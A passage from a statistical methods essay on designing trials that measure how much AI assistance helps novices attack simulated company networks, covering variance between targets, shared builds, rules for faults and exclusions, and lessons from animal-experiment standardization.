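total variance = person variance + target variance.

Suppose the standard deviation of log time is 0.8 across people and 0.4 across targets. Someone one standard deviation slower than average then takes 2.2 times as long, and a target one standard deviation slower than average multiplies the time by 1.5. The total variance is 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.80, which is 25 per cent more than the person variance alone. The standard error of the difference between the arms is √(2 × variance / n), where n is the number of participants per arm. Keeping the same precision therefore requires 25 per cent more participants, or 100 per arm instead of 80.

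If the targets' standard deviation is only 0.2, the total variance is 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68, and the trial needs about 6 per cent more participants than it would with identical targets, or 85 per arm. Halving the differences between targets saves 15 people per arm, but eliminating them entirely would save only five more. Beyond some point, staff time is better spent recruiting participants than making the targets more alike.

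This calculation assumes that each participant's target has its own quirks, unrelated to anyone else's. If many people attack copies of one build, they all face the same quirks, which can change the measured effect of AI much more than calculated here.

### People who share a build

Suppose the staff rebuild the network for every batch of 20 participants. A slow or awkward build affects everyone in the batch, so their results are somewhat similar. The intraclass correlation, ρ, is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between builds. If people differ as much as before, a ρ of 0.05 corresponds to a standard deviation between builds of about 0.18, so a build one standard deviation slower than average makes everyone in the batch take 20 per cent longer.

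The average of m independent results has a variance of σ²/m, where σ² is the variance of a single result. When the results are correlated, the variance of their sum contains m variances of σ² and m(m − 1) covariances of ρσ². Dividing by m² gives the variance of the average:

(σ²/m) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

The expression in square brackets is the design effect, the factor by which sharing a build increases the variance. When 20 people share a build and ρ is 0.05, it is 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95.

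This loss of precision applies in full if the trial assigns whole batches to one arm. Each arm's 80 people then come from four batches and provide as much information as 41 independent people. If success rates have the same ρ, the standard error of the 18-point difference rises from 7.0 to 9.8 points. With only eight batches, the researchers also have little evidence of how much batches vary. The usual adjustment for having so few batches gives a 95 per cent interval from about minus 6 to 42 points.

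Adding people to the same eight batches does little to reduce the standard error. Even with thousands in each batch, it could not fall below 7.0 points, which is what 80 people per arm would give if their results were independent. The researchers would need more builds to get below that.

Researchers can avoid nearly all of this by randomizing within each batch, so that ten people with AI and ten without it attack the same build. A slow build then delays both arms equally, as with individualized networks balanced across the arms. Only the variance within builds remains, so the design effect is 1 − ρ, or 0.95.

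*Design effect in multicenter studies* (Vierron and Giraudeau, 2009) gives a formula that covers both designs and everything between them. It was written for medical trials with several hospitals, but builds can take the place of hospitals. The design effect is 1 + (S − 1)ρ, where S measures how unevenly the arms are spread over the builds.

| How each batch of 20 divides between the arms | S | Design effect | Standard error of the 18-point difference |
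|---|---|---|---|
| 20 and 0 | 20 | 1.95 | 9.8 points |
| 15 and 5 | 5 | 1.20 | 7.7 points |
| As it happens, when each person is assigned by chance | About 1 | About 1.00 | 7.0 points |
| 10 and 10 | 0 | 0.95 | 6.9 points |

Mixing the arms within each batch gives most of the benefit, and balancing them exactly adds a little more. The analysis must also match the design. If researchers assign whole batches to an arm but analyse the 160 people as independent, they will report a standard error of 7.0 instead of 9.8 and too often find an effect where there is none.

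Mixing the arms doesn't cancel out a difference between builds that mainly affects one arm, such as a clock error that delays novices without AI. If the uplift from AI varies between builds with a standard deviation of 10 points, the standard error in the balanced design rises from 6.9 to 7.7 points.

In most sessions, Tularosa's researchers put all participants in the same condition so that nobody would overhear a warning. An uplift trial can put its arms in separate rooms and still give them the same build on the same day. The staff should then swap rooms regularly, because supervisors may affect results too. *Clustering in surgical trials*, a collection of measured correlations, finds that sizeable effects are plausible for individual surgeons as well as for hospitals.

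### Measurements from AI tests and cloud computing

The values of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.05 are assumptions. The closest measurements come from tests of AI agents and from cloud computing, and only some of them apply to people.

For *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, Anthropic ran one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks for AI agents, with six different limits on memory and processor use. The strictest setting gave each container exactly the recommended resources and stopped it if it exceeded them. With this setting, 5.8 per cent of tasks ended in infrastructure errors. Without limits, 0.5 per cent did, and the success rate was 6 percentage points higher.

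Fixing the errors accounts for only part of this gain. When Anthropic raised the limits to three times the recommended level, errors fell to 2.1 per cent, but the success rate didn't clearly change. Most of the runs that had crashed would have failed anyway. Removing the limits cut errors by another 1.6 points and raised the success rate by almost 4 points, because the model could use methods that needed more memory. On SWE-bench, a set of programming problems that need fewer computing resources, giving the model five times the memory raised scores by only 1.54 points.

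In the invented trial, a fault was assumed to be as likely to hit someone who would have succeeded as someone who would have failed. Anthropic's result suggests that this assumption can be too pessimistic for crashes that depend on what the attacker does. If scanning mainly crashes the targets of people who are making no progress, the crashes prevent few successes.

Anthropic's percentages don't apply to people, because a crash ends an agent's run, whereas staff can restart a person's machine and give back the lost time. But resource limits also favour some methods over others when people do the work. Anthropic describes a task for which some models begin by installing a large collection of software and run out of memory before writing any code. A participant who follows an AI's advice may do the same on the attacking machine, so a tight memory limit there could hold back only the assisted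 arm.

Staff can choose limits by running each task with far more resources than it should need, then lowering the limits to a level that doesn't change the results. Terminal-Bench did this for version 4.0, which also gives every task an eight-hour time limit.

The benchmark's maintainers had already repaired 28 of its 89 tasks for version 2.1, announced in May (Terminal-Bench, 2026). Nine of those relied on something online that had changed, even though the tasks ran from saved images. Eight didn't provide enough resources for at least one valid solution. One agent's score rose by 12.1 per cent after the repairs. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 per cent of the tasks in another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, are broken. Most of these faults are the same for every AI model, so they are better evidence of how often a baseline is wrong than of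 how much its copies differ.

Agents also get different results on the same target. *Patch-to-PoC* (2026) describes an agent that tried twice, with identical settings, to reproduce 100 known weaknesses in Linux. It succeeded 56 times in the first round and 52 times in the second, but the outcome changed for 18 of the weaknesses. The agent reproduced 11 of these only in the first round and seven only in the second. The average time differed by 18 per cent.

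With few attempts, this variation makes the true success rate hard to estimate. In UK AISI's tests, Mythos Preview completed a second range, "Cooling Tower", in three of ten attempts, so its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11 to 60 per cent. For whole benchmarks, *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) finds that single-run scores vary by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on which run researchers use.

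In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) gave six combinations of agent and model the task of improving a program that predicts flight delays. They ran each combination 52 times, which is more than most researchers do. They ran every combination on every machine, so a slow machine couldn't skew the comparison. Results from identical runs of one combination typically varied more than the averages of the six combinations did. Telling the agents apart would take about 39 to 113 runs of each.

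Each participant in a human trial attacks once, so the 0.8 for differences between people already includes good and bad days as well as skill, and the researchers shouldn't add this kind of luck again. They can measure how much the targets differ by running the same agent many times on freshly restored copies of each build, then separating the variance between builds from the variance within them. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) uses the intraclass correlation in a similar way to measure how consistently agents answer the same question.

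Such a test needs many runs. With eight builds, 20 runs on each and a true ρ of 0.05, the estimate would have a standard error of about 0.05, as large as ρ itself. The estimate also might not hold for people, because the agent may give up on a slow server that a person would wait for, or solve in seconds a problem that takes a person an hour.

Differences in computer speed seem to matter less. Henning, Vogel and colleagues (2025), in *When Should I Run My Application Benchmark?*, ran a data-processing program 2,366 times on Amazon's cloud over several months. In their main configuration, the standard deviation of its speed was 3.7 per cent of the average. The program was about 2 per cent slower at noon than in the early morning, and 2.5 per cent slower on Wednesdays than on Saturdays. If participants' times varied in proportion to the speed of their targets, a trial would need only 0.2 per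 cent more participants to offset a standard deviation of 3.7 per cent.

A small slowdown can still have a large effect if it makes a program exceed a time limit, as in the earlier example of the web application and its database. Henning and colleagues also saw outliers in fewer than one run in 500, and the slowest run reached 58 per cent of the average speed.

Lasting differences were larger than random ones. The program ran 21 per cent slower on one type of machine than on another, so a trial that used a different type for each arm would be biased. Three runs on one installation also resembled one another more than three runs on separate installations did. Such correlation is a drawback of using a shared build, although it was modest here.

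### When dropping people creates bias

Leaving out participants whose sessions a fault spoiled can change the results a lot. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (Erdem, 2026) gives an example. Four AI models each made 100 attacks on a practice server with three weak services. The rate of success against all three services ranged from 25 to 85 per cent.

One of the models, Claude Sonnet 4, succeeded in 61 of its 100 runs. An overload at Anthropic cut short the other 39, and an earlier draft of the study mistakenly reported the error messages as refusals to help. All 58 runs without such an error succeeded. The best of the other models succeeded in 85 per cent of its runs, so Claude ranks well below it if all runs count, but above it if the interrupted runs are excluded.

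Spreading Claude's attempts over more time would have reduced the problem. Erdem ran them all within seven hours, and the success rate against the web application fell from 84 per cent in the first half to 54 per cent in the second. If the attempts had been spread over the study's 60 hours, only about 12 would have run during those seven hours, and at the same rate the overload would have cut short about five.

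Leaving out the interrupted runs in that study gives a believable estimate of what the model can do, because the overload was unrelated to how well an attack was going. In an uplift trial, such an overload would affect only the assisted arm, and mainly the people who use AI most. In the study, eight per cent of Claude's requests failed. If failures were independent at that rate, someone who made ten requests would have a 57 per cent chance of at least one failure, compared with 15 per cent for someone who made two. Dropping everyone affected would therefore leave disproportionately light users in the assisted arm, and there would be no comparable group to remove from the unassisted arm.

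Targets that participants break themselves cause a similar problem. The next table covers the 12 assisted and four unassisted people whose scanning broke their targets. It varies their assumed chance of success on a working target, while keeping the overall rates at 38 and 20 per cent.

| Who breaks the targets | Measured difference if they count as failures | Measured difference if researchers drop them |
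|---|---|---|
| Typical members of each arm | 13.3 points | 18.0 points |
| Strong attackers, with a 60% chance of success | 12.0 points | 16.2 points |
| Weak attackers, with a 10% chance of success | 17.0 points | 22.4 points |

Dropping people who break their targets gives the right result only if they are typical of their arm. Otherwise the result may be too low or too high, and the researchers won't know which, because they never see how these people would have done with working targets. Counting them as failures gives a lower figure, but it clearly measures how often people succeed on these targets, including any they break.

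The bias can arise even when both arms have the same faults. Suppose the last login on the attack path fails in eight targets per arm, and only people who would otherwise have succeeded get far enough to notice. If the researchers drop everyone who reports the fault, they remove about three people who would have succeeded from the assisted arm and two from the unassisted arm, but nobody who would have failed. The measured difference is then 17.2 points.

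If they instead inspect every target and drop all 16 faulty ones, whether or not anyone noticed the fault, they recover the true effect of 18 points. The standard error rises only from 7.0 to 7.4. This works because the staff introduced the fault before the session, so neither the participant nor the AI influenced it.

Medical researchers make the same distinction. *Post-randomisation exclusions* (Fergusson, Aaron and colleagues, 2002) discusses a trial of a flu drug in 629 people who were treated for flu symptoms before their test results were available. Tests later showed that 255 of them didn't have flu. The drug shortened the illness by 30 per cent among those with flu and by 22 per cent among everyone in the trial. Both figures are valid because the drug couldn't affect who already had flu. Likewise, an uplift trial can report one effect for all targets and another for those that worked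 at the start.

Checks made after the trial starts are riskier. *A General Statistical Framework for Attention and Manipulation Checks* (Nakamura and Imai, 2026) reports that if a treatment affects the errors in a survey's attention check, analysing only the people who pass can cause substantial bias. A check that a target still works after eight hours of attack has the same weakness, because AI may have affected whether it still works.

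### Rules for faults

Staff can best find faults before anyone knows which arm will get the target. They can restore and check the target, replace it if it fails, and only then let the software assign the arm. That way, they don't have to exclude participants from the analysis because of a faulty target, and they can't be more careful with one arm's targets.

Trials need written rules for faults during the session. If the servers hosting the range fail, staff can stop that participant's clock and restart it after the repair. This is fairer than subtracting the lost time afterwards, which Cohen and colleagues did in 2001, because the participant gets the full session. If a participant's attack crashes a service, staff treat the crash as part of the attack and follow the restart rule set for every copy of the network.

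The participant's own tools can fail too. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (2026) gives the example of an AI agent that writes a faulty testing program, sees it crash and blames the target. Participants with AI may run more programs they don't understand and so mistakenly report more faults in the target. If staff accepted these reports without checking, they would give the assisted arm extra time.

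A reviewer's judgement can also favour one arm. Suppose eight people in each arm fail and report a doubtful fault. If the reviewer accepts all the reports from the assisted arm and none from the other, and drops those eight assisted people from the analysis, the measured difference rises from 18 to 22.2 points. An honest reviewer could do this if they were more willing to believe that something must have gone wrong when a person with AI fails.

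Reviewers should therefore know neither the arm nor the outcome. Fergusson and colleagues recommend this for medical trials, and they also recommend that reviewers use only information about the patient's condition before random assignment. In an uplift trial, reviewers could see the servers' records and the results of automatic checks, but not the chat or the participant's commands. This won't always hide the arm, because a burst of rapid scans in the logs may suggest that the participant used AI. A rule that software can apply is safer. For instance, the software could record a fault if the host doesn't answer a staff machine for five minutes and the hypervisor shows that the server was overloaded.

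Reviewers should also examine every session, not just those that drew complaints, since people in one arm may complain more. When Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka looked for runs that had broken the task's rules, they checked every program the agents produced and published the reason for each decision. Ten of the 312 runs had broken the rules, including the seven with the highest scores.

No list of rules will cover every fault. *The SHINE trial*, a study of breathing support for newborn babies, had to decide some exclusions after it had started. Its organizers showed three cases to an independent board without revealing the treatment or the outcome, then used the board's advice to write general rules. An uplift trial could do the same when a new kind of fault appears.

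If staff change the target during the trial, the analysis also needs a rule for the sessions already completed. Terminal-Bench's version numbers distinguish changes that require running the tests again, changes that require only new grading, and changes that require neither. Researchers can't repeat a session with the same person, but they can correct a scoring error if staff have kept every submission. If the network itself changes, they can treat the old and new versions as separate builds and compare the arms within each.

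The main analysis should still count every participant in the arm they were assigned to, as *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, the guideline for planning medical trials, recommends. It warns that dropping people is especially likely to cause bias if the reasons for dropping them, or how often those reasons occur, differ between the arms. A second analysis can leave out the sessions the reviewers ruled faulty.

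Researchers can also calculate the most that missing results could change the measured difference between the arms. For example, hosting faults might spoil four sessions in each arm, while the remaining 76 people in each succeed at the expected rates. If the four missing people with AI would all have failed and the four without it would all have succeeded, the difference is 12.1 percentage points. In the opposite case, it is 22.1. The same method works for incomplete AI tests. According to Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard*, OpenAI once ran only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified because of infrastructure problems. If a model solved 70 per cent of those 477, its score on all 500 could be anywhere from 66.8 to 71.4 per cent.

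### Adjusting for the speed of each target

Staff can time the reference attack on every target before its session to measure how slow the target is. The analysis can then include this time as a covariate (a variable that helps predict the result) to estimate how the arms would compare on equally fast targets.

Adjusting for reference time removes a share r² of the variance between targets, where r is the correlation between the reference time and the target's effect on people. If the standard deviation between targets is 0.4 and r is 0.8, the adjustment removes 64 per cent of that variance, and the trial needs about 87 people per arm instead of 100. If r is only 0.3, it removes 9 per cent, and the trial still needs 98 people per arm.

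A low correlation is quite likely, because the script's time depends mostly on how quickly the machines respond, while people lose much of their time to confusing messages and missed clues. The adjustment also can't correct for an unsolvable target. The staff must use the script's time from before the session, because the participant may have slowed the target since. If people with AI scan more and overload their servers, adjusting for the speed measured afterwards would remove part of AI's effect.

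A skill test before the trial may be just as useful. If its scores have a correlation of 0.5 with people's log times, adjusting for them removes a quarter of the person variance, or 0.16. This equals the whole target variance when targets have a standard deviation of 0.4. Researchers shouldn't count on either reduction in variance when they decide how many people to recruit, because they won't know the correlations yet. For example, the protocol of an exercise trial for people with lung disease, *Effects and mechanisms of supramaximal high-intensity interval training on extrapulmonary manifestations*, sets out adjustments for age, fitness and other variables but doesn't reduce the number of participants in advance.

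## Whether one identical target is the right aim: a lesson from animal experiments

Suppose the staff of a trial solve every problem described so far. All 160 participants attack exact copies of one network, nothing drifts or breaks, and AI raises the success rate by 18 percentage points. The result still describes only one network. If its hosts run common programs with well-known weaknesses, the AI system's training data may have covered them. On another company's network, participants might have to break in through a program the company wrote itself, and AI might add only 5 points. Making the copies of the first network more exact would not reveal this difference.

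Biologists have argued about the same problem for more than 25 years. They often use inbred mice, which are genetically almost identical, and keep them in matching cages on the same food. Even so, other laboratories often fail to reproduce their results.

### The standardization fallacy

Standardization makes animals more alike, so researchers need fewer of them to detect an effect. Textbooks also recommend it for getting the same result in different laboratories. In *Genetics of mouse behavior* (1999), John Crabbe and colleagues tested several strains of mice in three laboratories at once, with the same equipment and procedures. According to the review *Can animal data predict human outcome?*, the supplier shipped the animals on the same day, and the experimenters wore the same kind of gloves. The mice still behaved differently in each laboratory. In some tests, the size of the difference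 between strains also depended on the laboratory.

In 2000, the biologist Hanno Würbel coined the term "standardization fallacy" for attempts to make results more reproducible by standardizing experiments, at the expense of how widely the results apply. Each laboratory keeps its own conditions constant, but noise, smells, staff and microbes differ between laboratories. Suppose a drug works only in calm mice. A quiet laboratory finds a large effect, a noisy one finds none, and both report small margins of error. Würbel writes in *Why standardisation threatens reproducibility* (2018) that such results may be valid only under the conditions that produced them.

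No laboratory can copy another's mice along with their microbes and history, but the staff of a hacking trial can send an exact copy of their network to a second team. That team should measure about the same uplift. The agreement would be good evidence that the first team made no mistake, but no evidence about the uplift on other networks. Animal researchers can at least learn from conflicting results that an effect depends on local conditions, whereas teams using copies of one network cannot learn from each other's results whether the uplift depends on that network.

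### Varying the conditions on purpose

Würbel proposes deliberately varying the conditions within each experiment. In 2009, he, Helene Richter and Joseph Garner regrouped mice from an earlier multi-laboratory study to simulate experiments with uniform and with mixed conditions. Laursen (2009) reports in *Experimental design could reduce need for animal tests* that uniform conditions produced about ten times as many spurious results as mixed ones. Crabbe and the neuroscientist Richard Paylor wanted to see the idea tested in a real experiment.

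The following year, the team ran an experiment that repeated a comparison of mouse strains four times, varied only two conditions, and reported almost perfect reproducibility. In 2013, other biologists reanalysed the data and found no detectable benefit. The original analysis had treated 36 measures of behaviour as independent evidence, but many of them overlapped. A mouse exploring the edge of a box, for example, cannot be exploring the centre. Würbel, Richter and Garner (2013) replied in the same journal. A hacking trial could make the same mistake by counting flags, hosts reached and files copied as three separate confirmations that AI helps, when one early success leads to all three.

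By then the team had also tried the method in six laboratories. *Effect of Population Heterogenization on the Reproducibility of Mouse Behavior* (Richter, Garner and colleagues, 2011) compared two strains, using 384 mice in total. In each laboratory, half the mice were 12 weeks old and had the same nesting material. The other half were 8 or 16 weeks old and had either a shelter or something to climb on.

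Mixed conditions made the differences between strains slightly more consistent across laboratories. The improvement was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049), and it was not significant (p = 0.076) once the analysis allowed for cage position. The 29 measures came from five tests, so the objection about overlapping measures applies here too. Large disagreements between laboratories remained with both designs. Even with mixed conditions, one strain explored an unfamiliar object for longer than the other in Giessen but for less time in Zürich.

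Introducing other sources of variation has worked no better. *Using mice from different breeding sites fails to improve replicability of results* (2024) describes another experiment in six laboratories, in which the breeding site had little influence on the mice. In *Do multiple experimenters improve the reproducibility of animal studies?* (2022), von Kortzfleisch, Ambrée and colleagues had either one or three experimenters test the animals in each of three laboratories. The results were no more reproducible with three experimenters than with one.

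The critics are therefore right that researchers have not shown how to create useful variation inside one laboratory. Richter (2017), in *Systematic heterogenization for better reproducibility in animal experimentation*, also calls it unclear how to do this in practice. But these failures don't support standardization, because the laboratories still disagreed. The failures suggest that small, convenient changes don't reproduce the differences between laboratories. In a hacking trial, new passwords, addresses and file names are probably changes of this kind, because they leave the rest of the network the same.

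### Simulated studies in several laboratories

Running an experiment in several laboratories avoids having to guess which conditions matter. *Reproducibility of preclinical animal research improves with heterogeneity of study samples* (Voelkl, Vogt and colleagues, 2018) estimates the benefit using 440 published animal studies of 13 treatments for stroke, heart attack and breast cancer.

They began with 50 studies of cooling as a treatment for stroke and took the combined estimate, a 47.8 per cent reduction in brain damage, as the true effect. A computer then picked one study at random and used its published averages and standard deviations to generate results for 12 treated and 12 untreated animals, repeating this 100,000 times. To imitate a study in several laboratories, it divided the 24 animals among two, three or four of the published studies.

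| Laboratories sharing 24 animals | 95 per cent intervals that contained the true effect | Studies that missed the effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 18% |
| 2 | 73% | 14% |
| 3 | 83% | 13% |
| 4 | 87% | 13% |

A correct 95 per cent interval should contain the true effect 95 per cent of the time. The intervals from a single laboratory contained it less than half the time, because they allowed for differences between animals but not between laboratories. Using more animals made these intervals narrower and even less likely to contain the true effect. With more laboratories, the intervals for the other 12 treatments also contained the true effect more often.

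The simulation probably exaggerates the benefit of running a planned study in several laboratories. The published studies differed in strain, procedure and sometimes species, and Voelkl and colleagues acknowledge that laboratories following a common plan might differ less. Some improvement was inevitable, since the average of four varied studies tends to be closer to the overall average than one study is. The size of the improvement is still informative, because it depends on how much the results of real experiments vary.

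### How far the result from one network extends

The same reasoning applies to the invented trial. Let τ be the standard deviation of AI's true effect across networks, and k the number of networks in the trial. If the networks are a random sample from the population of interest, the choice of networks adds an uncertainty of

τ / √k

to the estimated average effect. If τ is 10 percentage points, one network leaves an uncertainty of 10 points about networks in general, however many people attack it. Three networks leave 5.8 points and ten leave 3.2.

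Differences between people add to this error. If s is the standard error from these differences alone, the total standard error is √(τ²/k + s²). With 80 people per arm, s is 7.0 points, as calculated earlier, and with 800 it is 2.2.

| Networks | Uncertainty from the choice of networks | Total with 80 people per arm | Total with 800 people per arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 points | 12.2 points | 10.2 points |
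| 2 | 7.1 points | 10.0 points | 7.4 points |
| 3 | 5.8 points | 9.1 points | 6.2 points |
| 10 | 3.2 points | 7.7 points | 3.9 points |

A trial with 160 people on two networks would therefore estimate the average effect across networks slightly better than one with 1,600 people on a single network. The larger trial's result would also look far more precise than it is. If researchers allowed only for differences between people, its 95 per cent interval would contain the average effect across networks 33 per cent of the time, compared with 74 per cent for a trial with 160 people on one network.

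The value of 10 points is an assumption, but not an unreasonably large one. RAND's novices gained 18 points on the easiest of its three attack chains, and almost nobody completed the other two. Counting those two gains as zero gives a standard deviation of about 10 points across the three chains, although three imprecise figures are weak evidence.

The assumption of random sampling is harder to satisfy. Nobody has a list of company networks to sample from, and companies would not let researchers copy their networks. If one team designs every network in a trial, its habits will make them alike. If those habits account for half of the variance in AI's effect across networks, testing ten of the team's networks leaves an uncertainty of 7.4 points, which is larger than the uncertainty from testing just two networks designed by independent teams. Designers also tend to reject networks that nobody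 can break into, so the trial's results apply at best to networks of moderate difficulty.

Psychologists have the same problem with words, pictures and other test items. In 1973, Herbert Clark criticized language researchers for testing a few words on many people and then drawing conclusions about the whole language. If people respond differently to 20 nouns than to 20 verbs, the difference may come from those particular words, and testing more people can't rule that out. Clark wanted researchers to treat the words as a sample, as they already did with the people.

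Jacob Westfall, David Kenny and Charles Judd showed in 2014 that a small number of items also limits a study's chance of detecting an effect, even with unlimited participants. Suppose the researchers in the invented trial somehow knew that τ was 10 points. With unlimited participants, they would have a 44 per cent chance of showing that AI helps on average across networks if they used one network, and an 88 per cent chance if they used three.

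### Several networks, each copied exactly

Researchers can use several different networks and still compare people working on identical copies. In a trial with 160 people, they might build four networks, assign 40 people to each, and randomly give 20 of them access to AI. Everyone assigned to a network gets an exact clone of it, so an unusually hard or slow network holds back both arms equally. All four networks should be in use throughout the trial, so that a change over time is not mistaken for a difference between networks.

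Voelkl, Altman and colleagues (2020) recommend this kind of design in *Reproducibility of animal research in light of biological variation*. Researchers divide the animals into blocks, keep conditions the same within each block and vary them between blocks. This usually needs no more animals than a fully standardized experiment if the researchers want to estimate only the average effect.

The networks should differ in ways that might change how much AI helps. For example, one could use common programs, while another uses a program written for the invented company. One could be tidy, and another could contain years of abandoned accounts and misleading files. Having different teams design the networks would probably add more useful variety than asking one team to vary its own work.

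Four networks are too few to show where AI helps most. With 20 people per arm, the difference measured on each network has a standard error of 14 points. Even if AI's true effect were the same on all four, the measured differences could easily range from 0 to 35 points. If two of the networks were tidy and two untidy, researchers would need four times as many people to compare AI's effect on the two types as precisely as they measure its average effect.

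The analysis can address only these four networks or networks in general. Suppose the measured average is 18 points. For the four networks, the 95 per cent interval runs from about 4 to 32 points. For networks in general, a typical interval would run from about minus 9 to 45, because researchers must also estimate τ from only four results. Researchers can reasonably report both. In *Heterogeneity of animal experiments and how to deal with it*, Voelkl and Würbel (2024) discuss several ways to analyse subgroups, including separately or pooled. Researchers should choose one before they see the results.

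Trials could also use estimates of τ from earlier trials. Voelkl and colleagues describe a method that uses earlier studies from several laboratories to widen the margin of error of a new single-laboratory study. The method needs a reliable estimate of how much the effect varies, which most animal studies lack. If researchers published the uplift on each network separately, later trials could begin to use this method.

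### What an extra network costs

Each extra network needs its own design, build files, clues, reference attack and checks. If staff want the 149 successful reference attacks calculated earlier for one path on each network, they need 596 for four networks. The Charles River developers took 20 to 40 working days in total to build most of a scenario.

Suppose building and checking one network costs as much as recruiting and supervising 20 participants, and the whole budget would pay for 240 participants if networks were free.

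| Networks | Participants the remaining budget pays for | Standard error for networks in general |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 220 | 11.7 points |
| 2 | 200 | 9.5 points |
| 4 | 160 | 8.6 points |
| 6 | 120 | 9.1 points |
| 10 | 40 | 14.4 points |

Four networks give the best result here, but most of the gain comes from adding the second. *Reproducible preclinical research*, a commentary on the animal simulations, also notes that the largest improvement came from adding a second laboratory. If a network cost as much as 60 participants, two would be the best number. Staff attention is also limited, and the faults in four poorly checked networks could outweigh the benefit of the extra variety.

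### When one network is enough

A second network adds little precision to a very small trial. With ten people per arm, it reduces the standard error for networks in general only from about 22 to 21 points, because most of the error comes from differences between people. In the animal simulations, dividing 12 animals among three laboratories instead of using one raised the share of studies that missed the effect from 30 to 36 per cent. A pilot trial should therefore normally use one network.

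Testing on one network can also settle some narrower questions. If researchers want to know whether AI can ever enable novices to break into a realistic company network, a clear result on one is enough. A company that wants to know how much AI would help someone attack its own network needs a good copy of that network, not a varied sample of networks. Researchers can also use the same network to track AI systems over time, although a system that does better on it may not do better elsewhere.

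One network would also be enough if AI's effect varied little between networks. If τ were 2 points instead of 10, using a single network would raise the standard error only from 7.0 to 7.3 points. But researchers need evidence from earlier trials on different networks that the variation is this small. Voelkl and colleagues accept strict standardization only when earlier work has shown that the result holds under other conditions, or when the question is limited to one setting. They also want researchers to state which population their conclusions cover. For a trial on one network, that might be "novices attacking this 40-host Windows network", and the headline result should include those words.
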